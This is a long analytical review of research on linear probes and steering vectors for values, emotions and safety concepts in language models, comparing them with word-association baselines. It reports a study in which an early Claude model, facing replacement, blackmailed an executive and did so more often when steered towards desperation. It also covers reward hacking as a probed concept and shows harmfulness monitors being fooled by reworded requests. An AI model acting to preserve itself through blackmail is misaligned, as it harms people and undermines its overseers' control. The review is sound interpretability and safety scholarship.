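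The value's name probably can't explain the result either. The prompt for the stories didn't forbid the name, but eight of the ten event stories in the appendix don't use it. The other two use it to say that the value is absent, as in a story about a scientist who persists out of ego and "not by courage". Still, Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for the stories without the name. Typical vocabulary could also help a probe, since a story about patriotism is likely to mention soldiers or a nation. Ruling this out requires a separate test against word associations.

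It is less certain that the result would hold for texts where the value is less obvious. GPT-4o wrote the training sentences, scored the words and wrote many of the events, so a probe may partly detect how GPT-4o writes about a value. The passages from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN reduce this worry, but the researchers selected them for their relevance to the values, which tends to exclude texts where a value such as courage is easy to miss.

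A more basic limitation is that a story can be relevant to a value without being a case of it. GPT-4o's scores measure how much a word brings the value to mind, and a story can do that by describing the value's absence. In one appendix story, a tailor measures precisely but then sews hastily, leaving crooked seams. Qwen3-8B judged this story to be related to discipline, partly because it shows a lack of discipline. That is a sensible answer to a question about relevance, but a detector for disciplined behaviour shouldn't score the crooked seams highly.

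The probes may therefore pick out stories about a value, including ones where nobody shows it. To test this, one could write pairs of stories with the same setting and characters, in which a soldier either holds his position or runs away. If the courage probe gave both the same score, it would be responding to the topic. The ten-by-ten table can't reveal this because it compares courage stories with stories on other topics, such as rest.

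### Probing the reasoning about decisions

At the third level, concrete–concrete, the model chooses between two actions, and the probes score its reasoning. The matched probes again gave the highest scores. This seems like the most demanding test, because the value would have to show up while the model is deciding what to do.

The prompt makes the test easier by asking the model to analyse the story "only from the perspective of human-value". The reply is therefore a discussion of values, which may well name the value in question and probably resembles the explanations used in training more closely than the event stories do. This makes the result weaker evidence of transfer than the result for events. It also provides little evidence about whether the value is active when a model makes a choice without being told to think about values.

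### Steering judgments and choices

Zhang and colleagues also steered each model along the probes' directions while it processed the text of an event, then asked it whether the text was related to the value, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options. Positive steering raised the average probability of "Yes", and negative steering lowered it. For decisions, they measured the probability that the model would choose the action that reflected the value, which also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

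In one example, a boss offers concert tickets for the weekend of a long-planned hike with a friend. Llama 3 8B chose the hike without steering, but strong steering towards individualism made it choose the concert. We would expect this if the direction influenced how much weight the model gave to personal interests.

The direction could also influence the answers simply by making "Yes" or "A" more likely whatever the question. GPT-4o wrote the choices under instructions to put the action that reflects the value first, as option A, so a direction that only favoured the letter A would look like one that favours the value. The letter also isn't always a reliable guide to the model's decision. In a story about a free dessert, option B is to decline because you are already full. Without steering, Llama 3 8B answered "A" but then gave the wording of option B. Reversing the order of the options would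 have helped to show how much of the effect comes from the letters.

In a further test, models judged whether replies to requests from a public dataset were reasonable, with each reply chosen to reflect a value. The appendix gives eight examples from Mistral 7B, one for each value tested. With positive steering, the model answered "Yes" in all eight. In the curiosity example, the reply refuses to answer a detailed question about brain chemistry. Steering towards curiosity changed Mistral's judgment from "Unknown" to "Yes", although a curious person would be more likely to object to the refusal.

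Hahami and colleagues show how to check for this kind of bias. They injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. They then repeated the injections with questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections changed the model's preference for "YES" over "NO" almost identically for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength. The apparent ability to detect injections was a general shift in how the model answered yes-or-no questions.

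The same thing may not have happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Hahami and colleagues found a large shift towards "YES" only for injections in the earliest layers. In the middle layers, which Zhang and colleagues mostly used, the average shift was small and towards "NO". Lindsey ran a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers. The bias evidently depends on the model, the layer and the vector, so researchers have to measure it each time. Zhang and colleagues report no such control. They could, for example, have steered towards curiosity and asked whether the text was related to patriotism.

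Adding these directions changes a model's answers about uncertain events and choices, and this is the one result that has held up. The changes are consistent with the model using the direction to judge whether the value is present, but the experiment can't yet rule out a general preference for certain answers. Even if the effect is specific to the value, it doesn't make the model better at recognising cases. For example, steering Qwen3-8B towards integrity made it count a dishonest book review as related to integrity, on the grounds that the reviewer had compromised their integrity.

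### Why judgments about descriptions didn't move

Steering had no visible effect on judgments about the abstract explanations. The average probability of "Yes" stayed at about 50% at every steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors", which steering can't easily move. They also suggest that the explanations lie in "safe regions", where a shift in the activations has hardly any observable effect.

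A simpler explanation is that the models were already almost certain of their answers. Roughly half of the explanations discuss the value and usually name it, while the rest are unrelated to it, so it is easy to tell whether an explanation is related to patriotism, for example. Zhang and colleagues note that nearly all the texts received probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the average of 50% doesn't mean that the models were undecided.

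Probabilities near 0 and 1 are hard to move. Suppose steering triples the odds of "Yes", $p/(1-p)$. For an ambiguous event with a probability of 0.50, the odds go from 1 to 3 and the probability rises to 0.75. For an explanation at 0.99, the odds go from 99 to 297, but the probability rises only to 0.997. For one at 0.01, it rises to 0.03. If half the explanations start at 0.99 and half at 0.01, their average rises by about one percentage point, from 0.50 to 0.51, compared with 25 points for the event.

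How the events were selected increased this contrast. The prompt asked GPT-4o for stories whose relationship to the value was ambiguous, and the steering analysis then excluded events that the model had judged too confidently. The two levels therefore differed in ambiguity as well as abstraction, and ambiguity alone could have produced the result. Zhang and colleagues partly recognise this when they say that polarised judgments are hard to steer. Their idea of safe regions is compatible with this explanation, but nothing in the data favours stable anchors.

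Steering strength also varied. For equality in Qwen3-8B, the scaling factor was 0.04 for events, 0.02 for the generated choices and 0.07 for the requests from the public dataset. The appendix lists no factors for the abstract explanations, so readers can't check whether steering was as strong for them as for the events.

The null result also cannot replace the missing control. If steering made "Yes" more likely in answer to any question, that bias would be just as hard to detect in judgments that were already near 0 or 1.

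A better experiment would include abstract texts that are hard to judge and events that are easy to judge. One such text could be a general account of why people like to know what their neighbours earn, which might or might not count as curiosity. The experiment would measure changes in the logarithm of the odds, so that tripling the odds counts the same from any starting point. If steering then changed judgements of ambiguous events but not of equally ambiguous abstract texts, that would be some reason to think that abstract values are more stable.

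## Do directions learned from example stories recognise cases that never name the concept?

Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on explanations that usually named the value. Researchers can also learn a direction from stories that show a concept without naming it, then test it on new situations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, directions learned this way respond to situations that only imply an emotion, and the activation along some of them shifts when only one number in a sentence changes. In smaller open models, similar directions sort new stories almost perfectly. Neither result shows how many real cases the directions miss.

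### Making emotion vectors from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words, ranging from "happy" and "afraid" to "droopy" and "vindictive". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings. In one story for "calm", a man learns that his colleagues have cancelled his surprise party because the office flooded. He leans back in his chair, decides this works out fine, and starts typing at his usual pace.

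The team then ran the stories back through the model. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, because the emotion may not be clear before then. If $m_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes what all the texts share, as in Lindsey's method. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the subtraction should also remove much of the effect of topic.

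The last step removes variation unrelated to emotion. The model wrote dialogues with no emotional content, on topics such as programming and unit conversion, and the team found the directions along which the activations for these dialogues varied most. They removed enough of these directions from every emotion vector to cover half the variance. Removing a direction $u$ of length 1 from an emotion vector $v$ means replacing $v$ with $v - (v \cdot u)u$. If $v$ is (3, 4) and $u$ is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). This step made the readings less noisy from token to token, but the main findings held without it.

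A direction learned only from stories that avoid an emotion's name can still make the model more likely to produce that name. The "desperate" vector directly makes "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely as next words. Steering with an emotion vector while the model completed "He feels" also made the matching emotion word more likely.

Scherbakov and colleagues criticise the subtraction. Most of the 171 emotions are unpleasant, so a vector for "calm" may mainly represent being pleasant. In an invented example, activations have two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for agitation. Calm is (1, −1), sadness is (−1, −1), and fear and anger are both (−1, 1). Subtracting the average of the four, (−0.5, 0), from calm gives a calm vector of (1.5, −1). A joyful, excited story at (1, 1) then scores 0.5 for calm and a sad one at (−1, −1) scores −0.5, though neither is a good case of calm.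 If joy replaces fear in the set, the average becomes (0, 0), the calm vector becomes (1, −1), and both stories score 0. So each vector's meaning depends on the other emotions in the list.

The model wrote the stories for each emotion independently, so stories on the same topic can differ in plot as well as emotion. One topic is a letter hidden in a used book. In a story for "afraid", the letter accuses someone of doing something to her husband, and the narrator remembers that her stepfather died in a convenient accident. Stories for other emotions don't need a suspicious death, so the "afraid" vector could partly represent crime as well as fear.

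### Situations that imply an emotion

In the first test on cases, the team wrote 12 messages to the model, each meant to suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a parent says their daughter took her first steps today. In another, someone says their dog died this morning after fourteen years together. The team compared the activations just before the model's reply with each of the 12 emotion vectors. The vector for the suggested emotion was generally more similar to the activations than the other vectors were.

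This is modest evidence, because there is only one message per emotion and all of them are clear examples. The messages also contain many words that hint at the emotion. The one for "desperate" mentions unemployment, lost savings and an eviction notice, and the one for "angry" ends with "I want to scream." A detector that just added up emotional scores for individual words might also do well on them.

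### Changing only a number

The second test changes only the painkiller dose in a user's message, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, the "afraid" vector responds more strongly as the dose becomes life-threatening, while the "calm" vector responds less strongly. The Decoder gives the range of doses as 500 to 16,000 milligrams.

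This is the stronger test because the vocabulary can't explain the change. "Took", "back" and "pain" contribute the same amount to every version, so a detector that adds up word scores can respond only to the numeral, and 8,000 is frightening only in combination with "mg" and the name of the drug.

A second template makes the point more sharply, since its wording is cheerful. The user feels really great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, has no more pain and wants help getting more. At the digit that differs, early layers show no clear difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector responds more to the larger dose, and the gap is pronounced just before the reply. This is what we would expect if the model works out the danger from the whole sentence. (A later reanalysis asked whether word associations could still account for the emotion results, which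 the next section takes up.)

Two simpler explanations need ruling out. The vectors might respond to large numbers in general, which can be tested with templates where a larger number is good news, such as how many months someone's savings will last. They might also respond only to something being wrong. That would raise "afraid" and lower "calm" too, so the test for fear in particular is whether "afraid" rises more than "sad" or "angry". The 12 scenarios do separate the emotions from one another, but their wording is less controlled than the templates'.

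### Whose fear is it?

The cheerful overdose message describes a situation that calls for alarm, but nobody in it is afraid. If "afraid" applies only to situations in which someone feels fear, the message is not a case of it, and a detector for frightened people should give it a low score.

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as tracking whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and to predicting what comes next. The readings therefore depend on where in the text they are taken. In eight prompts where the user's mood differed from that of the expected reply, readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to readings just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The later readings better predicted the emotional tone of the reply, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones. The "loving" reading rose before the reply in all eight prompts,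 including one where the user complained that the last response was useless. So the "afraid" reading in the dose test may partly reflect an alarmed answer that the model is about to give.

The vectors track more than whether an emotion is being discussed. When a user says that they are *not* feeling an emotion, early layers respond to the emotion word much as they do without the "not", but the response drops almost to zero by the late layers. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test on their probes, which may respond even to stories about a value's absence.

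The team also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence refers back to each of them. At a word like "her", activation of the vector for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" has no emotional content, so here too the response depends on what the model has inferred about the situation.

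### Do the vectors affect what the model prefers?

The results so far come from reading the vectors. To find out whether the vectors also influence the model's choices, the team listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. They used all 4,032 ordered pairs, so that each activity appeared equally often as option A and option B and any bias towards one letter would cancel out. The choices gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

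The team then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors' activation on the words describing the activity. The "blissful" vector's activation had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, and the "hostile" vector's had a correlation of −0.74.

Much of this comes from the 16 of the 64 activities that are unsafe or misaligned, such as planning a terrorist attack or escaping human oversight. Most of them have low "blissful" readings and low ratings. Among the other 48, the correlation between the published "blissful" readings and the ratings is only about 0.49. Some individual results are also odd. Working on something genuinely boring has a "blissful" reading of 0.023, slightly higher than the 0.022 for being genuinely thanked, although the model strongly prefers being thanked.

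Steering gives causal evidence that the emotion vectors affect the model's preferences. The team added a vector to the activations for half of the activities while the model read the options. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model would otherwise choose an activity over an alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the better a vector's readings predicted preferences, the larger its steering effect tended to be in the same direction (a correlation of 0.85).

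Unlike the dose test, this shows that changing activity along these directions changes what the model chooses. But the steering strength, 0.5, was high. At the same strength, steering with "blissful" made the model stop describing defrauding the elderly and talk about brightening someone's day instead. At 0.3 it still named the fraud but called it delightful. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model failing to identify the option.

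The preference results also provide little evidence about particular emotions. A language model's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is correlate at 0.76 with how the emotion's vector relates to preferences. A direction for general pleasantness might have produced about the same results as the one for "blissful".

Other steering results are harder to explain by pleasantness alone. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had information that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of only 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. But steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. If the vectors differed only in pleasantness, those two should have had opposite effects.

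### From emotions to a thousand concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues applied the same idea to 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety. They paired each concept with an opposite, which addresses their own objection to averaging over a list. One pair contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the way it earns credit without achieving the goal. The only human input was a one- or two-sentence description of each contrast, which the team drafted with help from language models.

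For every pair, two language models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, wrote stories in five languages and ten genres, including diaries, memos and fables. Each combination of model, language and genre had ten settings. For each setting, the model wrote two stories with the same characters and circumstances, one for each side of the contrast. This gives $2 \times 5 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ stories per side and 2,072,000 in all, for about $500. Each vector is the difference in means between the two sides, again leaving out the first 50 tokens. The team made vectors for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

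The stories rarely name their concepts, although the generation prompt doesn't seem to have banned the names. For the median pair, none of the 2,000 stories contains the name of the side it illustrates. Most of these directions, like the emotion vectors, come from cases rather than labels.

### Good sorting from an unstable direction

Eight stories per side were enough for the vectors to sort new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 across the three models. But a second vector for the same pair, built from 8 other stories, pointed in quite a different direction, with a cosine similarity to the first of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to between 0.985 and 0.997 and the similarity to between 0.91 and 0.93.

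An example with three numbers shows how two such different vectors can both work. Suppose the real difference between honest and deceptive stories is entirely in the first number. One small sample happens to give the vector (3, 3, 0) and another gives (3, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is $9/18 = 0.5$. A new deceptive story has activations (4, 1, 2) and an honest one (1, 2, 1). The first vector scores them 15 and 9, and the second scores them 18 and 6, so both put the deceptive story higher. Each vector includes an accidental feature of its sample, but that feature changes the gap between the scores by only 3, while the real difference contributes 9.

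Ordinary sampling error is enough to explain the figures. Treat each vector as the true difference $v$ plus a random error $e$ that is unrelated to $v$ and to the error in the other sample. The expected similarity is then roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{|v|^2}{|v|^2 + |e|^2}$$

A similarity of 0.43 with 8 stories means that $|e|^2$ is about 1.33 times $|v|^2$. Using 128 stories, 16 times as many, should reduce $|e|^2$ to about 0.083 times $|v|^2$. This predicts a similarity of 0.92, which is almost exactly what the team found.

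The instability matters when a case is unusual. Suppose an honest story has activations (1, 5, 1). The first vector scores it 18, above the deceptive story's 15, while the second scores it 6 and ranks the two stories correctly. Two vectors with equally good test scores can disagree about such cases. An apparent mismatch between a vector and its concept might then result from using too few stories, and disappear with more. For example, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) rebuilds the 171 emotion vectors in two open models from stories that each model wrote, to see whether the writer makes a difference. It uses nine stories per emotion, so some of the differences between its directions could be sampling error. Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200 per emotion, which should leave much less.

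Concept vectors take more stories to settle when the two sides of a contrast use similar vocabulary, with rank correlations of about 0.6. Truthfulness against lying and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5% of pairs in all three models, probably because a liar and an honest witness can say much the same things. A method tested mainly on contrasts with more distinct vocabulary, such as formal against casual, will therefore look more reliable than it is for deception.

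### New languages, genres and writers

Next, the team left out all the stories in one language, built the vectors from the rest and tested them on the omitted stories. The median AUROC was at least 0.997. It was at least 0.999 when they left out a genre instead, and at least 0.993 when they left out the stories written by one of the two models. A vector learned without any Russian stories can sort Russian ones, so it doesn't depend on particular English words.

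The choice of writer affected the directions more than these scores suggest. Vectors from the Qwen stories and the DeepSeek stories had a median similarity of about 0.87. Vectors from random halves of the full set, which are just as large, had a similarity of more than 0.99, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. The two writers seem to portray some of the same concepts differently. Both followed the same instructions and wrote matched stories meant to make the contrast clear, so the test doesn't include subtle cases or stories written by people.

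A probe that works on held-out synthetic text may still fail on other text. To detect emotions that a speaker has but doesn't show, Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish 15 emotions in generated dialogues. Its accuracy on held-out examples ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

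### Finding some cases is not the same as covering the concept

Scherbakov and colleagues therefore also tested their vectors on 128,000 conversations between users and chatbots and 128,000 passages from the web, none of them written for the purpose. For each side of each pair, they kept the 128 highest-scoring texts and marked the spans where the vector responded most strongly. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether the marked spans expressed the concept, and a text counted as verified if at least one clearly did.

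Every pair had at least one verified example in every model, and about nine in ten had at least 64 out of a possible 256, counting whichever source did better. Overall, 49 to 54% of the selected texts passed. That is a good result for a thousand concepts, many of them rare in ordinary text, and the emotion probe that failed on real documents would probably not have achieved it. However, a judge that is told which concept to look for may pass texts too easily, so the percentage would be easier to interpret alongside the pass rate for randomly marked spans.

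Real text can also name the concept. If the top passages for honesty include people talking about honesty, they show that the vector finds relevant text, but not that it recognises cases that never name honesty. The same limit applies to the emotion study, in which the team searched ordinary documents and inspected the passages with the strongest responses.

A more basic limitation is that the test checks only the top of the list, so it measures precision (the share of selected texts that are genuine) but not recall (the share of all genuine cases that the vector selects). Suppose half of the top 128 texts for courage are genuine, so the vector has found 64. Precision is 50%, but recall could be 80% if the sample contains 80 texts that show courage, or 3.2% if it contains 2,000, and the test can't show which is true.

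With 2,000 cases, even a perfect detector would find only 128 of them in its top 128, so low recall at this cutoff wouldn't show that the vector is poor. The ranks of the other cases matter more. They might be just below the cutoff, in which case lowering it would find them, or near the bottom because the vector responds to soldiers and burning buildings but not to an employee who quietly corrects her boss. Checking the top 128 would produce the same verified examples either way.

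*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder feature can seem to stand for a clear concept but not respond to any new examples of it. The paper compares how interpretable each feature looks with its sensitivity, meaning how reliably it responds to newly generated texts that should activate it. Eight features had an interpretability score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Three of these may be false alarms, because the new texts opened with the words that should have activated the feature.

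To estimate what a vector misses, researchers have to label texts without regard to their scores. If 1,000 texts drawn at random from outside the top 128 included 15 that showed courage, then about 1,900 of the 127,872 texts outside the top 128 would show it. Reading those 15 would also give a first idea of which kinds of courage the vector misses. If a concept appears in only one text in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain no cases, so researchers would have to collect or write some without using the vector.

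## Do these directions track the concept or its usual vocabulary?

Sofroniew and colleagues banned each emotion's name from their stories, but a story about grief can still mention a funeral, a widow and a black coat. Other stories about grief use many of the same words, which stories about pride mostly lack. A detector could therefore sort the stories well by their vocabulary alone.

Vocabulary is often good evidence that a concept is present, because most stories about widows at funerals involve grief. It is unreliable when a writer describes grief in unusual words, as in "He laid two plates for supper, then put one back", or when the usual words describe something else, as in an undertaker's price list.

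### Replacing the model with averaged word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tests this explanation by rerunning published analyses with static word embeddings in place of a language model's activations. He uses three standard sets, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, each of which gives every word a fixed list of 300 numbers. A text's representation is the average of its words' vectors $s_1, \dots, s_n$, so its score along a direction $w$ is

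$$\bar{s} \cdot w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \cdot w$$

Each word adds a fixed amount to the sum, whatever surrounds it. "Sharp" counts the same in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit", and "the dog bit the man" gets the same score as "the man bit the dog". If this method passes a test, the test doesn't require a representation of anything beyond vocabulary. Barenholtz treats the results as a lower bound on what word statistics can achieve, because a richer record of which words occur together could do better.

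Averaged static word vectors are a stronger baseline than keyword counts. If the training texts mention a knife and a new text mentions a scalpel, the keyword counts from training provide no information about "scalpel". But the static vectors for the two words are similar, because both words appear near words like "cut" and "blade".

### Places and dates

The method is easiest to check on facts about the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to predict where a place is, or when a historical figure died, from Llama-2's activations on the name. They took the results as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics.

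They measured accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Llama-2 scored 0.88 to 0.91 on coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 on year of death, depending on its size. Using the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people and the same training and test split, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and got 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death.

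Word averages are at a disadvantage because names are ambiguous. For example, Paris in Texas shares most of its name with Paris in France. Barenholtz therefore also tried a set of static vectors with one for each Wikipedia article. The next table compares the methods on the test items that have an article vector.

| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, km | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, years |
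|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors nearly match Llama-2 on dates. The comparison unfairly favours them, because each vector is already tied to a particular person, while Llama-2 has to identify the person from the name. Even so, this shows that fixed associations are enough to reach most of Llama-2's performance on dates.

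Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's remaining advantage lies mostly in placing things in the right country or century. A predictor given only each place's country would reach an $R^2$ of 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama-2, though it was lower still for GloVe, at 0.06. One might expect this pattern from word associations, because places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions.

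One of Barenholtz's own analyses suggests that Llama-2 has more detailed information than this. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by getting countries right, so it may neglect finer differences. When he removed everything in the activations that country could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, they fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the detail isn't in the static vectors. It could come from something like a map, or from richer associations, such as which towns appear together in the same articles. Neither the activations nor the static vectors could predict the coordinates of a continent left out of training.

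### Pain and the absence of pain

Barenholtz next examined *The Pain Axis* (2026), by Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg. They found a direction in each of 25 open models that separates sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from sentences about fear, other bad feelings and neutral events. The models' AUROCs on held-out sentences ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. An independent review had found that keyword methods reached only 0.73 and concluded that the separation didn't depend on vocabulary. But averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, about halfway between the keyword methods' score and the models' scores.

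The study also included injuries that the text described as painless. Word averages distinguished these from painful cases at least as well as the models did, so passing this test doesn't require understanding. On a scale where the pain sentences average about 0.7 and the controls about −0.7, the word averages placed the painless injuries between −0.07 and −0.67, while the models placed them between −0.4 and 0.3. The word averages probably did well because a writer has to use words like "numb" to say that an injury doesn't hurt, and those words lower the score.

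The word averages had more trouble separating sentences about pain from sentences about intensely exciting, pleasant experiences, with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71. Tagliabue and colleagues report that the direction separated the two in every model, so vocabulary alone doesn't seem to explain that result.

### Emotions in stories that never name them

The emotion test is the most relevant to the question of labels and cases. The original stories weren't available, so Barenholtz used a set that another researcher had generated with the same prompt, using Qwen2.5 7B. The set contained stories for 12 emotions on 100 topics, along with some neutral dialogues. Qwen often named the emotion despite being told not to, and 493 of the 1,300 texts had to be discarded, nearly all for that reason, leaving 709 emotion stories.

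Barenholtz followed Sofroniew and colleagues' method but averaged word vectors instead of activations. He built each emotion's direction from stories on three-quarters of the topics and tested it on 188 stories about the remaining topics. He also made a second direction for each emotion without using stories, by taking the static vector for the emotion's name and subtracting the average of the vectors for the other eleven names. The table gives the AUROC for separating one emotion from the other eleven, and how often the correct emotion's direction scored highest.

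| Static vectors | From stories: AUROC | From stories: correct | From the name alone: AUROC | From the name alone: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 41.5% | 0.75 | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48.4% | 0.78 | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51.1% | 0.80 | 31.4% |

Guessing evenly among the emotions would be right 8.3% of the time, and always choosing the most common one would be right 11.2% of the time. The directions made from stories did better than the ones made from names. But the directions made from names still achieved about 75 to 80% of the story directions' improvement over guessing in AUROC, and more than half of their improvement in accuracy.

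A direction made from a label can pick out cases that never use the label, even without a language model. The vector for "grief" is similar to the vectors for "funeral" and "widow" because the words appear in similar contexts, so a story containing those words scores highly for grief. This may also partly explain Zhang, Kang and colleagues' finding that probes trained on explanations of a value respond to stories about it. Barenholtz didn't rerun that study, so nobody knows how much of the response averaging word vectors would reproduce, but the emotion result makes it reasonable to expect a good part of it.

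Stories that a model writes on request may be full of clichés, so Barenholtz also used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions. Directions learned from some of the comments sorted others with an average AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82. He then removed about a quarter of the comments, all those containing any of 244 emotion words, and the scores fell by only about 0.01. Evidently, removing comments that name emotions leaves most of the other vocabulary that indicates them.

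*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) collected the 20 documents that most strongly activated each of 171 emotion vectors in a language model. Only 148 of these 3,420 documents contained the emotion's name, and the strongest activation fell on the name itself in only nine. The vectors therefore detect more than their labels, but they could still be responding to associated words. The token with the strongest activation isn't a reliable guide to what a vector detects, because random directions also tended to peak at certain tokens for reasons unrelated to emotion.

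### How far the baseline reaches

The emotion comparison doesn't include any language model's scores on the 709 stories, so it can't show how much better activations would do. It also uses only 12 emotions, while the original study used 171, many of them close in meaning. Word averages might do much worse at telling apart emotions whose stories share nearly all their vocabulary. A much smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories, and smaller models may choose more predictable words, though the Reddit comments make this concern less serious.

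Success with word averages doesn't establish that a language model relies on vocabulary either, because a model could get the same score by representing the concept. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The word-average baseline also can't address steering, since there is no running model whose output could change. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude blackmail someone more often, which showed an effect on the model's behaviour that no score on stories could show.

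### Could a word average pass a test that changes only a number?

Sofroniew and colleagues' dose test changed only the number of milligrams in a message about a painkiller. Barenholtz says that word averages can't address tests like this. Strictly, word averages can score the two versions differently, but only in a way that tests on other sentences would reveal.

If two messages of $n$ words differ only in a number, all the other words cancel out, and the scores differ by

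$$\frac{(s_{8000} - s_{1000}) \cdot w}{n}$$

Suppose we score a message for fear by averaging the scores of its word vectors, and "8000" scores 0.32 while "1000" scores 0.10. Changing 1000 to 8000 in "I just took 1000 mg of tylenol for my back pain", which has 11 words, raises the score by $0.22/11 = 0.02$, as a correct response to danger would. The same change in "My savings will cover my rent for 1000 more days", which has ten words, raises the score by 0.022, even though more savings are good news. A word average can't raise the score in one sentence and lower it in the other, because whether the score rises or falls depends only on the scores of the two numbers.

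A representation that gets both sentences right must combine the number with the words around it. Claude shows some sign of this, since the difference between the doses appeared only in later layers.

Passing both tests would rule out averages of single words but not every kind of association. Medical websites may often mention large doses of a drug near words like "poisoning", so a system that stored associations for whole phrases might also pass. To handle unfamiliar combinations, though, it would have to combine information about the amount, the unit and the substance, which is hard to distinguish from working out that the dose is dangerous.

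### Probes that look for harmful requests

Companies can use probes for harmfulness to flag malicious requests before a model answers them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined such probes in open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe to distinguish a set of malicious requests from a set of ordinary ones, using the last layer's activations at the last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same sets.

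A much simpler method, based on counts of single words and short word sequences, did nearly as well. It estimated from the training texts how much more common each was in malicious requests. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. The malicious requests therefore differ so much in wording from the others that high accuracy on these sets is weak evidence that a probe detects harm.

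The team then tried to separate the harm from the phrasing. They asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous terms in each malicious request with harmless words and leave the grammar and length alone. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On these cleaned texts the correct answer is "benign", so accuracy is the share that the probe doesn't flag. (One table caption in the article says that the probes kept high accuracy on the cleaned texts, which contradicts the figures in the table.)

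Accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original data to between 8% and 37%, meaning the probes flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless requests. Accuracy mostly recovered when GPT-4o reworded the cleaned requests to change their instructional phrasing but keep their harmless meaning. The table shows results for probes whose ordinary training set was Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

| Malicious dataset and model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
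|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| AdvBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench, Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

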